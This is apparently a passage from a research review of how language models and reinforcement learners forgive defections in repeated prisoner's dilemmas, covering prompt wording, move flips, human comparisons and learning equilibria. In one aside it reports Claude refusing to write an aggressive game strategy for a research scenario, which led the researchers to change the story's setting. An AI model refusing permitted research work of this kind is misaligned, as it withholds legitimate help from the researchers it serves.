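The models responded differently to the same added sentences. When asked to think about fairness, Gemini forgave nearly every time, while Claude still retaliated every time. Asking these two models not to exploit produced almost the reverse pattern. Llama was the most forgiving of the five models without any added sentence, but it was the only one that kept retaliating when asked to be a saint.

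None of these sentences mentions mistakes, yet such changes in wording can turn a model that always retaliates into one that never does. This makes it less surprising that a warning about errors changed GPT-4's play. It also makes it risky to call a model forgiving or unforgiving from its behavior under one prompt.

The instruction to maximise points had its largest effect on the first move, before anyone had defected. With that instruction, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each defected on the first move in all 50 trials, although the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points.

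The prompt "Play like a pro" made Claude harsher, but in a way that would help two copies of it cooperate with each other. Claude cooperated after defecting against a cooperating partner in 5 trials, down from 50, while its other responses stayed the same. This pattern is close to win-stay, lose-shift, and two copies playing it would end a dispute after about two disrupted rounds. With a 1 per cent error rate, their calculated share of cooperation rises from 74.5 to 97 per cent.

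Information about the length of the game mattered too. Pal and colleagues told the models that the interaction would end after each round with some probability. Even at 1 per cent, which means a hundred rounds on average, Llama adopted the grim rule and stopped cooperating after any outcome that included a defection. Its calculated cooperation in self-play fell from 96 to 1.5 per cent. GPT-4o became more cooperative after mutual defection, cooperating in 17 out of 50 trials. Claude didn't change, even when the probability of ending was 50 per cent.

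With the 1 per cent line, GPT-5 moved closer to Forgiver, cooperating after exploiting its partner in 43 trials instead of 27. With this change, two copies would need about eight rounds to recover instead of three, because the one that cooperates after its own slip gets punished for longer.

In a last variation, Pal and colleagues raised x, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating. Mutual cooperation paid 10 and mutual defection paid x, while a lone defector got 10 + x and the partner got 0. As one would expect, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 broadly became less forgiving as x rose. Gemini cooperated after mutual defection in 36 trials at x = 1 and in none at x = 4. Claude kept playing Forgiver at every value up to 9.

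After being exploited, Llama cooperated 30 times out of 50 at x = 3, 5 times at x = 5 and 22 times at x = 8, with no clear pattern. By Molander's formula, the highest safe level of generosity in this game is 1 − x/10, or 20 per cent when x = 8. Llama forgave 44 per cent of the time at that value, often enough for a partner to gain by defecting now and then.

### When the model sees more of the history

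The rules above come from prompts that mention only one earlier round, but most experiments give a model the whole history. When Pal and colleagues repeated their questions with prompts that gave the outcomes of the last two rounds, some of the rules changed.

Claude retaliated more. It had always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but now it defected if its partner had exploited it in the round before that, which can restart a dispute that both sides had ended. GPT-5 became slightly more lenient, and sometimes cooperated after being exploited if it had exploited its partner one round earlier. It seems to have treated its partner's defection as a justified response to its own, much as contrite tit-for-tat would.

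The paper describes Llama inconsistently. It lists Llama among the models that always defected after being exploited, then adds in the same sentence that Llama cooperated unless it had been exploited twice in a row. The second version fits better with the paper's remark that Llama was too cooperative here to sustain an equilibrium. If it is right, a longer history made Llama lenient and Claude vengeful, so more memory doesn't push all models in the same direction.

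Small details in the prompt can strongly affect whether Gemini cooperates. When the prompt said that both players had defected "in the previous round", Gemini cooperated in 21 out of 50 trials. When it said that both had defected in the first round and that this was the second, Gemini cooperated in 4. In self-play, such a low rate of cooperation would make recovery from an early round of mutual defection very unlikely.

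Pal and colleagues also ran real games of ten rounds with the full history, pairing each model with every other and with a copy of itself. When they told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout. When the stated length was exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. The known ending that complicates the GPT-4 result therefore had almost no effect on these newer models. The games don't show whether cooperation recovers after a defection, because no model defected early enough for its partner to respond.

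Very long histories can produce odd behaviour. In an experiment by Fontana and colleagues, summarised by Pal and colleagues, Llama 2 could see every previous round of a 100-round game against an opponent that always defected. After round 50 it started to cooperate unconditionally. If we only counted cooperative moves after a defection, this would look like forgiveness, but cooperating with that opponent only lost points.

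### Comparing measures of forgiveness

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* measured forgiveness during play. Its agents saw up to 20 past moves, knew the probability that the match would end, and were told to maximise their total score. The table compares two of its tournaments, in which each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. In the first, two language models played mostly against ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat. In the second, three language models played each other, a program that inferred its opponent's strategy, and a random player.

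| Model | Opponents | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly classic programs | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly language models | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly classic programs | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly language models | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly language models | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

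After being exploited, GPT-4o mini was three times as likely to cooperate in the second tournament as in the first, with the same instructions. These percentages therefore depend on the opponents as well as the model. CD covers both a defection by a partner that has cooperated for ten rounds and a defection by one that has defected all along, and the mix varies with the opponents. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* ran each tournament only once, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

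Two copies of a model recover immediately from a lone defection only if the exploited player forgives and the defector stops defecting. Multiplying the two rates from the second tournament gives a 41 per cent chance of this for Claude 3 Haiku, 15 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 1.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are again only calculations, and they assume that the rates would stay the same in self-play. They suggest that "unforgiving" describes some models much better than others, even among small models of roughly the same generation.

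*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses a broader measure, the share of a partner's defections that a player answers immediately with cooperation. The paper describes language models as generous, but its table of forgiveness scores covers only classic strategies. Some of those scores can't be right under the paper's own definition. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, scores 100 per cent, when a strategy that copies every defection should score 0. The paper's claim about generosity is therefore hard to check.

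Like Affonso's forgiveness rate, the definition depends only on the next move, so it can't distinguish brief retaliation from permanent retaliation. Against the program that defects once, Forgiver and Grim both retaliate in round two, but Forgiver cooperates from round three onwards while Grim keeps defecting. Both score zero because each responded to the only defection it saw by defecting.

Most of the detailed evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier. Of the more recent models, Affonso included Claude Opus 4.6 among the 25 tested, Monoli and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview against a permanent defector, and Ufeoshi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 46 per cent of the time after a one-sided defection by a partner that didn't apologise, compared with 0 out of 50 for Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiment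 by Pal and colleagues. The prompts were very different, which may explain part of the gap. The games run by Ufeoshi and colleagues also ended one move after the defection, so it isn't known from them whether the newer Claude would end a feud or, like Forgiver, keep it going.

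## Language models when moves are actually flipped

The recovery times calculated for GPT-4o, Claude and the other models assumed that each would keep following its inferred rule after moves started going wrong. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Richard Willis and colleagues ran 1,000-round matches with the usual payoffs. In the noisy matches, they deliberately gave each player's move a 10 per cent chance of being flipped.

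Before these matches, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies in plain language, and GPT-4o translated all of them into Python. The resulting programs then played each other, and no language model chose a move during play. The experiment therefore shows how well the models plan for accidents, not how they react to one. Willis and colleagues chose this design partly because, in earlier research, models that picked one move at a time had missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their last move. People can also inspect a program before they let it play.

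### Writing a strategy in advance

Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each kind for each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game and asked for a strategy. The "refine" prompt had the model criticise its first draft and rewrite it. The "prose" prompt told a story with the same incentives, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, and avoided the language of game theory. The model planned for the story first, then learned the rules of the game and adapted its plan to them. (One story originally involved academics hiding findings from a colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.)

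The paper does not say whether the prompts mentioned the flips. It describes only one fixed set of strategies for each model and prompt, which suggests that the same strategies played in matches with and without flips. If the prompts did not mention the flips, the models, like the entrants to Axelrod's tournaments, had no reason to build in error correction. If the prompts did mention them, the results reflect worse on the models, which could have prepared for the errors.

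### What the flips cost

The table shows the average payoff per round when two cooperative strategies by the same model met.

| Model and prompt | No flips | 10% flips | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, refine | 2.99 | 2.61 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 2.82 | 2.74 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 2.07 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 2.86 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
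| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 2.64 | 2.51 | 0.13 |

Some of the fall in score is unavoidable. At this error rate, two players who always mean to cooperate average 2.89 points, 0.11 less than they would without flips. With the default prompt, GPT-4o's strategies lost another 0.27 points and Claude's another 0.81 because of how they responded to the flips.

At a 10 per cent error rate, the calculated self-play payoffs were 2.74 for generous tit-for-tat, 2.60 for win-stay, lose-shift, and 2.25 for tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's default strategies match win-stay, lose-shift, and its prose strategies match generous tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues describe the cooperative and neutral strategies as broadly following tit-for-tat, but GPT-4o's score too well for plain tit-for-tat, so many of them must have some way of ending cycles of retaliation.

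Claude's default strategies average 2.07 points, less than two players would get by tossing coins. This figure averages matches between 25 different programs, so it doesn't show that a typical Claude strategy is worse than tit-for-tat. The average would also be 2.07 if a fifth of the matches scored the same as a match between two grim players (1.37 points) and the rest scored the same as one between two tit-for-tat players.

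This average payoff of 2.07 allows mutual defection in at most 42 per cent of rounds, slightly below the paper's estimate of about half. With 10 per cent of moves flipped, at least 18 per cent of rounds have a lone defector, even if both players always intend the same move, and those rounds average 2.5 points per player.

Claude's strategies often compared the two players' total scores, unlike GPT-4o's. This comparison alone doesn't explain the low payoffs. Suppose Alice and Bob each defect only when they are behind. If Alice defects by accident in round five, Bob falls 5 points behind, so he defects in round six. Alice is ahead, so she cooperates in that round, which levels the scores, and both cooperate in round seven. Solving a Markov chain over the difference in their scores gives two such players an average of 2.80 points per round at a 10 per cent error rate. That is more than generous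 tit-for-tat earns, so Claude's programs presumably combined the comparison with harsher conditions.

The prose prompt helped Claude most. Without flips, its prose strategies did worse than its default ones (2.64 against 2.99), but with flips they did much better (2.51 against 2.07). The paper suggests that Claude understands accidental aggression better when it thinks about a real-world situation. The payoffs can't show this, because any strategy that is slower to retaliate would produce them, whether or not Claude wrote it with accidents in mind. The prose prompt also reduced the differences between attitudes. With flips, every pairing of Claude's aggressive, cooperative and neutral prose strategies gave between 2.19 and 2.53 points, so part of the change may be that Claude paid less attention to the attitude it had to express.

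### Populations that copy success

Willis and colleagues also asked which attitude would take over if successful players multiplied. They used a Moran process, a standard model from evolutionary biology, with 12 players. Each player has an attitude and uses a randomly drawn strategy with that attitude in each match. After all pairs have played, one player is copied with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen player. The process repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude.

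If attitude made no difference to scores, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting players. The aggressive attitude would take over in a third of the runs if four of the 12 players started with it, and in two thirds if eight did. The researchers ran each condition 100 times. The table gives the results for GPT-4o's three prompts and two of Claude's, along with how far an aggressive player's score falls below the average of the others in the starting population, calculated here from the payoffs the paper reports.

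| Model and prompt | Aggressive at start | Shortfall, no flips | Shortfall, 10% flips | Runs ending aggressive, no flips | Runs ending aggressive, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 4 of 12 | 16% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, default | 8 of 12 | 0% | 9% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, refine | 4 of 12 | 12% | 5% | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, refine | 8 of 12 | 12% | 6% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, prose | 4 of 12 | 18% | 5% | 13% | 23% |
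| GPT-4o, prose | 8 of 12 | 18% | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 4 of 12 | 39% | 20% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude, default | 8 of 12 | 19% | 10% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude, refine | 4 of 12 | 17% | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Claude, refine | 8 of 12 | 12% | 2% | 50% | 60% |

Flips raised the share of populations that ended up aggressive in nine of the ten rows. Willis and colleagues propose that noise hides aggression. When moves can flip, a player can't be sure that a partner who breaks a run of mutual cooperation is trying to exploit it, as it could be without errors. It may therefore retaliate less, so a restrained aggressor can profit.

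They didn't test this idea, and it has a problem. The players are fixed programs, so each makes the same move after the same history whether or not moves can flip. A program can allow for the chance that an aggressor's move was accidental only if the model wrote that tolerance into it.

With the refine prompt, aggressive strategies earned less from cooperative ones when moves were flipped, falling from 2.57 to 2.47 points for GPT-4o and from 2.18 to 2.02 for Claude. If noise hid aggression, these earnings should have risen. Aggressive populations still became more common in all four refine rows. Cooperative strategies lost even more when they played each other, so the aggressors' disadvantage shrank and the results moved towards what chance alone would produce.

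That simpler explanation fits all ten rows. More populations ended up aggressive in every row where the flips reduced the shortfall, and fewer did in the one row where the flips increased it. In that row, populations using GPT-4o's default strategies started with eight aggressive players. Without flips, an aggressive strategy was the best reply to another aggressive one, earning 1.81 points while a cooperative one earned 1.55. With flips, it earned 1.52 and the cooperative one 1.69, so aggression lost its advantage in a mostly aggressive population. The share of populations that ended up aggressive fell from 66 to 59 per cent, which is consistent with these payoffs, but with 100 runs a fall that small could be chance. The three no-flip percentages for that row also add up to 102, so one of them is slightly off.

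Hidden aggression could still play some part with the prose prompt, because GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned more against cooperative ones when some moves were flipped (2.53 points instead of 2.29). However, aggressive strategies also earned more against each other (1.93 instead of 1.65). Accidental cooperation can explain both increases, because it interrupts mutual defection.

### Departures from a rule without any flips

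Language models can also play inconsistently when nobody interferes with their moves. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens. They ran ten-round games between copies of the same model, in five languages, with one-line instructions such as "You are selfish." They multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which should make no difference to a player who cares only about points.

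They compared each player's ten moves with the moves that four simple rules would have produced in the same situations: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The implied error rate was the share of the ten moves that broke the closest-matching rule.

| Model | Implied error rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.103 |
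| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.108 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.207 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.212 |

Han and colleagues rightly warn against reading too much into these rates, which look comparable to the 10 per cent flips above. A player can get a high rate without making any mistakes. Suppose it follows grim perfectly and its partner defects in rounds three, five, seven and nine. The player cooperates for three rounds and then defects for seven. These moves depart from always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift three times each, so the player's implied error rate is 0.3.

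The estimate can also be too low, because it uses whichever rule fits best. Two players who tossed a coin for every move would break the best-fitting rule in about 3.3 rounds out of ten on average, a score of 0.33, so the 0.21 for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Nano is closer to random play than it appears.

Grok and Qwen made the same move in all ten rounds in about 60 per cent of their games, compared with 9 per cent for Claude Haiku. One of the two unconditional rules fits such games perfectly, so the low rates for Grok and Qwen also don't show that they carry out a reciprocal strategy accurately. Across all the models, about 95 per cent of the games that the researchers' classifier labelled tit-for-tat didn't match that rule exactly.

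A random flip is equally likely in every round, whatever the situation, but how often the models broke their closest rules changed with the payoff units. From the smallest payoffs to the largest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's departures rose from 0.5 to 1.4 rounds per game, while Grok's fell from 0.9 to 0.4. The models also tended to repeat their own moves. Each model's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, though only slightly for Claude Haiku. One unexpected defection was therefore likely to lead to another, whereas random flips in consecutive rounds are independent.

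Such a departure also differs from a flip because the model chose the move. When a flip turns Alice's cooperation into defection, she knows she meant to cooperate and can accept one round of punishment. But when a model defects in a round where tit-for-tat would have cooperated, nothing in the history marks the defection as a mistake.

If a model gave three unreadable answers in a row, the program recorded a defection, a small part of the procedure that did resemble an execution error. The researchers capped such cases at 2 per cent in each run. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the only model with complete records, had none in 40,000 decisions.

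### Randomness in choosing a word

Some inconsistency comes from the temperature setting. At temperature 1, a model picks each next word according to the probabilities it assigned. At 0.1, it first raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) gives an example in which a small model, Gemma 2B, assigns a probability of 56 per cent to cooperating and 43 per cent to defecting. At temperature 0.1, the chance of defecting would fall to about 6 per cent. With an 80 to 20 split, it would be about one in a million. A low temperature therefore rarely produces odd moves unless the model is close to undecided, whereas a flip is just as likely when the model is certain.

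The main temperature result comes from a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, which played games of up to 50 rounds at temperature 0.1 against a partner that defected at random with a fixed probability. When the partner never defected, Mixtral's games fell into two groups, one in which it defected about 20 per cent of the time and one in which it defected about 80 per cent of the time.

Chojnacki attributes the split entirely to the temperature, because the prompt and the partner's moves were the same in every game. But the paper shows no games at temperature zero, so it doesn't establish how much the change from 0 to 0.1 mattered. The histories also differed between games, since they included Mixtral's own moves. If Mixtral happened to defect early, every later prompt listed that defection and the 7 dollars it earned, with no retaliation from the partner, so a single close decision could change the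 rest of the game.

The games in which the partner occasionally defected are more relevant to accidents. A partner who always means to cooperate, but whose moves flip 10 per cent of the time, produces the same kind of record as one who defects at random 10 per cent of the time. When the partner defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, Mixtral's games again formed two groups, with defection rates of around 20 and 90 per cent. A game's group depended largely on its opening rounds. Mixtral usually began by defecting, then tended to switch to cooperation if the partner was cooperating. If the partner's first moves were defections, Mixtral kept defecting for most of the game.

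Of the experiments in these studies in which a model chose every move, this one comes closest to a test with flips, but Mixtral's own moves were never flipped and its prompt didn't mention errors. The partner also never retaliated. Always defecting earns the most against such a partner, so a defection rate of 90 per cent isn't clear evidence of a grudge.

### How people respond to flips

People are a useful comparison because economists have tested them with and without flips. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In most sessions each move had a 1/8 chance of flipping, and in others it was 1/16 or zero. The instructions stated the error rate. Players learned when their own move had flipped, but not when their partner's had.

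The experimenters also varied the benefit of cooperation. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8. With the smallest benefit, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. With the larger benefits, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and at the 1/8 error rate people cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time.

The next table compares games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The figures for play without errors come from this experiment's error-free sessions and two earlier experiments.

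| Behaviour | With errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Returned to cooperation after it had broken down | 18–33% | 6–28% |
| Used a strategy that looks back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

Errors made people much more lenient but only a little more forgiving. Most people overlooked a first defection, but once cooperation had broken down, few tried to restore it in any given round. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections, and some of them then defected permanently. Few people played tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. In the games that could support cooperation, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

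This tolerance protected cooperation when errors were fairly rare. With the largest benefit, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent at an error rate of 1/16, and 59 per cent at 1/8.

The earlier experiments used different payoffs and game lengths, so the columns aren't fully comparable, but the gap in the first row is still too large to ignore. A language model whose prompt doesn't mention errors should therefore be compared with people in games without errors, 13 to 42 per cent of whom cooperated after a first defection, rather than with people who knew that moves could flip, 63 to 77 per cent of whom did. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues questioned never cooperated immediately after being exploited, so they look harsher than even the people who played without errors. But most people would look unforgiving too if experimenters had tested them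 only in games without errors.

### Models choosing each move under imposed flips

Fudenberg and colleagues flipped some of the moves that people chose, but no experiment in this section gives comparable results for language models. Willis and colleagues flipped moves chosen by programs, and Han and colleagues and Chojnacki had models choose every move but didn't flip any. The blog post *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice* describes language models playing with a 10 per cent error rate, but it gives no detailed results. So none of these studies reports measurements of how often two copies of a language model return to cooperation after a real accident, how long that takes, or how much a warning in the prompt helps.

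Such a test would also need several versions of the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed only how the prompt presented a player's persona, leaving the strategic content the same. In ten-round games between two copies of GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98 per cent with a plain version to 23 per cent with a more descriptive one. An effect of that size could easily mask the effect of a few flipped moves.

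The same experiment gives some idea of what flips might do in self-play. Changing the persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against four fixed opponents. It moved the rate by 75 points when two copies played each other, because each copy was also reacting to the other's changed behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed larger effects in self-play, while DeepSeek v3.2 showed a smaller one. Testing accidents against a fixed program could therefore understate the damage in self-play for some models and overstate it for others.

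The experimenter would also have to decide how to record a player's own accidents. A person who learns that her move was flipped knows she didn't choose to defect, but a language model that reads only "you defected" in its history can't tell whether it chose to. Since the models in the payoff-scaling games depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, a model might follow an accidental defection with a deliberate one. Even a partner who makes full allowance for accidents would then have reason to doubt that the first defection was a mistake. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, which started from a 1 per cent probability of hostility, a second defection in a row raised that probability from 8 to 45 per cent at a 10 per cent error rate.

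## What training with errors teaches reinforcement learners

If accidents happen during training, they affect a reinforcement learner's rewards, and it adjusts its strategy without being told that moves can go wrong. It may not become more forgiving, though, because it learns what earns more reward against its training partner, and forgiving some partners doesn't increase its reward.

### Learning from situations that rarely occur

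Each Q-learning update corrects only the estimate for the move just made, so any errors in the other estimates remain. Ueda (2021) points out in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* that Q-learning converges on the right values if the learner keeps trying every move in every situation. But some situations hardly ever come up in a cooperative game.

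Suppose a learner and its partner both play win-stay, lose-shift, and the partner never slips. The learner explores by moving at random in 1 per cent of rounds. Half of those moves match the move its rule prescribes, so it departs from the rule in one round in 200.

To learn whether forgiveness is worthwhile, the learner has to cooperate after being exploited. This partner defects only in response to a defection, so the learner is exploited only if it departs from its rule twice, first by defecting and then by cooperating while the partner retaliates. That sequence occurs about once in 40,000 rounds. Cooperating after being exploited takes a third departure, so the learner tries it about once in 8 million rounds. If 1 per cent of the partner's moves flip, the learner is exploited about once in 100 rounds and tries forgiveness about once in 20,000, which is 400 times as often as without errors.

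A learner's own exploration mostly teaches it what happens after it defects. To learn what to do after being exploited, it needs a partner that sometimes defects by accident or while exploring.

Errors are part of the game, so they keep happening even if the experimenter switches exploration off after training. Standard Q-learning values a move as if the learner will always make its best move from then on, so its estimates leave out the learner's own future exploration. They do include the effects of future errors and the partner's exploration, because both affect the rewards the learner receives. Some related methods also account for the learner's own exploration, so an agent that trains with one of them and then stops exploring has trained for a noisier game than the one it ends up playing.

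If the game sometimes flips the learner's own moves, the learner also has more trouble telling which move is better. With an error rate of ε, the difference in value between intending to cooperate and intending to defect is 1 − 2ε times the difference between actually cooperating and actually defecting. At a 10 per cent error rate, the gap shrinks by a fifth. It doesn't change sign, so errors can make forgiveness the better choice only through their effect on later rounds.

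### Learning from a grim partner

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) trained a Q-learner against the memory-one version of grim, both without errors and with grim making the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The learner remembered one round, started with every estimate at zero, used a learning rate of 0.2 and moved at random 1 per cent of the time.

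| Discount factor | Best reply to error-free grim | Learned without partner errors | Learned with 1% partner errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Grim | Grim | Grim |
| 0.2 | Always defect | Grim | Always defect |

With a discount factor of 0.2, later rounds count for little, so the learner should take the 6 points at once. After mutual cooperation, defecting is worth 6.25 in total and cooperating 5.25. Without partner errors, the learner got this wrong because grim let it try defecting after mutual cooperation only once. Suppose it cooperates for a while and then defects for the first time. One update moves the estimate for defecting from zero to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The partner defects from then on, so mutual cooperation never returns and the estimate stays at 1.2. By then the estimate for cooperating has risen to nearly 5, so the learner wrongly rates cooperating higher.

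A partner that makes errors will occasionally cooperate after a defection. If the learner explores by cooperating in the same round, they return to mutual cooperation, and the learner can try defecting again. For a learner that now prefers to defect, this happens only about once in 20,000 rounds, but in a long enough run it corrects the estimate.

Training with errors made the learner's strategy more accurate and less cooperative. Errors teach a learner more about what follows a defection, which with a grim partner is usually more defection. At a discount factor of 0.9, the errors didn't change the strategy at all, because a learner gains little by forgiving a partner who will keep defecting.

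A much more patient learner would have reason to keep cooperating while its grim partner defects. With errors, the partner eventually cooperates by mistake, after about 100 rounds on average, which restores mutual cooperation if the learner is still cooperating. The learner gives up about 1 point in each round of waiting, then earns 4 a round until the next error. Solving for the best reply with Usui and Ueda's payoffs shows that the wait is worthwhile when the discount factor is above about 0.98. Above that threshold, training with errors should produce a learner that always cooperates, but Usui and Ueda tested only discount factors of 0.9 and 0.2.

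*Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) works out the best replies for players who value all rounds equally and slip very rarely. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner 1. The best reply to grim is to always cooperate if c is below 1/3, and to play grim if c is higher. A player who always cooperates against grim gets mutual cooperation in a third of rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that player averages 1 point a round, the same as under mutual defection.

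Two learners that both play grim have the same incentive to wait for a slip. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that grim becomes unstable when both learners value the future highly and rarely explore. In the game it studied, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and the partner gained 5.

### Which strategies two learners can settle on

When both players learn, each one's best reply changes as the other's strategy changes. Usui and Ueda simplified the problem by having the players take turns, so that one learns a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. The process can stop at a shared strategy only if that strategy is a best reply to itself in every situation, including those that arise only after a mistake. Of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, only always defect, grim, and win-stay lose-shift pass this test over a range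 of discount factors.

Neither tit-for-tat nor Forgiver is a best response to itself, with or without errors. If the partner is about to make the same move in two situations, the learner faces the same future in both, so the same move must be best in both. A partner playing either strategy cooperates after mutual cooperation and also after defecting while the learner cooperated. The learner should respond to both situations the same way, but a learner playing either strategy cooperates in the first and retaliates in the second. Generous tit-for-tat has the same problem unless the learner is exactly indifferent between retaliating and forgiving.

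A learner paired with tit-for-tat usefully learns to stop retaliating. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor above 2/3, its best reply is to always cooperate. But if its partner learns next, the partner's best reply to unconditional cooperation is to always defect. When the first learner trains again, it learns to defect too.

The condition for win-stay, lose-shift is easy to derive. Suppose two players use it and have just cooperated. Cooperating for the next two rounds earns R + γR, where γ is the discount factor. Defecting once and then following the rule earns T + γP, because a round of mutual defection follows. After that, both plans lead back to cooperation. Defecting is therefore unprofitable if

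γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. A learner's discount factor is below 1, so defection always gains slightly, as the earlier comparison of 5 + 1 with 3 + 3 suggested.

Errors make the condition stricter. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift always intend the same move as each other. A round in which both intend to cooperate is worth (1 − 2ε)(R − P) more to each than one in which both intend to defect. A defection now lowers the chance of the better round by 1 − 2ε, because the partner's own move may also have gone wrong. The immediate gain from defecting is T − R if the partner cooperates and P − S if it doesn't. Putting these together gives

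γ ≥ [(1 − ε)(T − R) + ε(P − S)] / [(1 − 2ε)²(R − P)].

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) derive an equivalent condition for learners that explore. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which win-stay, lose-shift is a best reply to itself, calculated from this formula for the payoffs in several studies.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | No errors | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
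|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (the usual payoffs) | 1.00 | None | None | None |
| 6, 4, 1, 0 (Usui and Ueda) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 (Barfuss and Meylahn) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 5, 4, 0, −1 (Geng and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

"None" means that the formula gives a number above 1. With the usual payoffs, even a player who values all rounds equally does better by always defecting against win-stay, lose-shift. At a 1 per cent error rate, that player earns 2.985 points a round by defecting and 2.95 by using win-stay, lose-shift too.

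That leaves grim and always defect. With the usual payoffs and a 1 per cent error rate, grim is still a best reply to itself if the discount factor is above about 0.51. So two learners that remember only one round, play for the usual payoffs and rarely slip have no shared deterministic strategy they can settle on that reliably repairs cooperation. The studies in which learners discover win-stay, lose-shift used payoffs with a weaker temptation to defect, so they provide little evidence about how forgiving a learner would be in the game that most language-model experiments use.

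A longer memory would give learners more strategies to choose from. Prudent Pavlov, the more cautious variant of win-stay, lose-shift, can be a best reply to itself even with the usual payoffs, at least when there are no errors. Ueda gives three other examples of two-round strategies that learners could settle on. He also proves that strategies that are stable for learners with short memories remain stable with longer ones, so grim and always defect are still possible outcomes. A learner with a two-round memory also has to learn what to do in 16 situations instead of four, and most of them are rare once cooperation is established.

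### How learners reach win-stay, lose-shift

Several strategies can be stable in the same game, and where a pair of learners ends up depends partly on chance. Barfuss and Meylahn measured how much chance contributes. With their payoffs (T = 1.5 or 1.25), always defect and win-stay, lose-shift can both be stable, and so can grim at some discount and exploration rates.

They first made learning deterministic by replacing each update with its exact average. The learners started from random estimates, and at most 40 to 50 per cent of the starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. This required both the learning rate and the exploration rate to be low, and values below 0.1 were sufficient.

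The learners then updated from limited samples of actual play, in batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and random moves in 10 per cent of rounds, the share of 1,000 runs in which the pair played win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to over 80 per cent. This took on the order of 100,000 rounds, compared with a million for learners that updated after every round.

These fluctuations are misjudgements that a learner makes because of a small or unlucky sample, whereas an execution error changes a move. Errors affect which strategies are stable, and fluctuations affect which of the stable strategies the learners find. A pair stuck in mutual defection may overrate cooperation for a while, try it, and discover that it works. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift withstands such misjudgements better than the other two strategies, grim and always defect. In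 their runs, the shares of learners playing those two rose at first and then fell.

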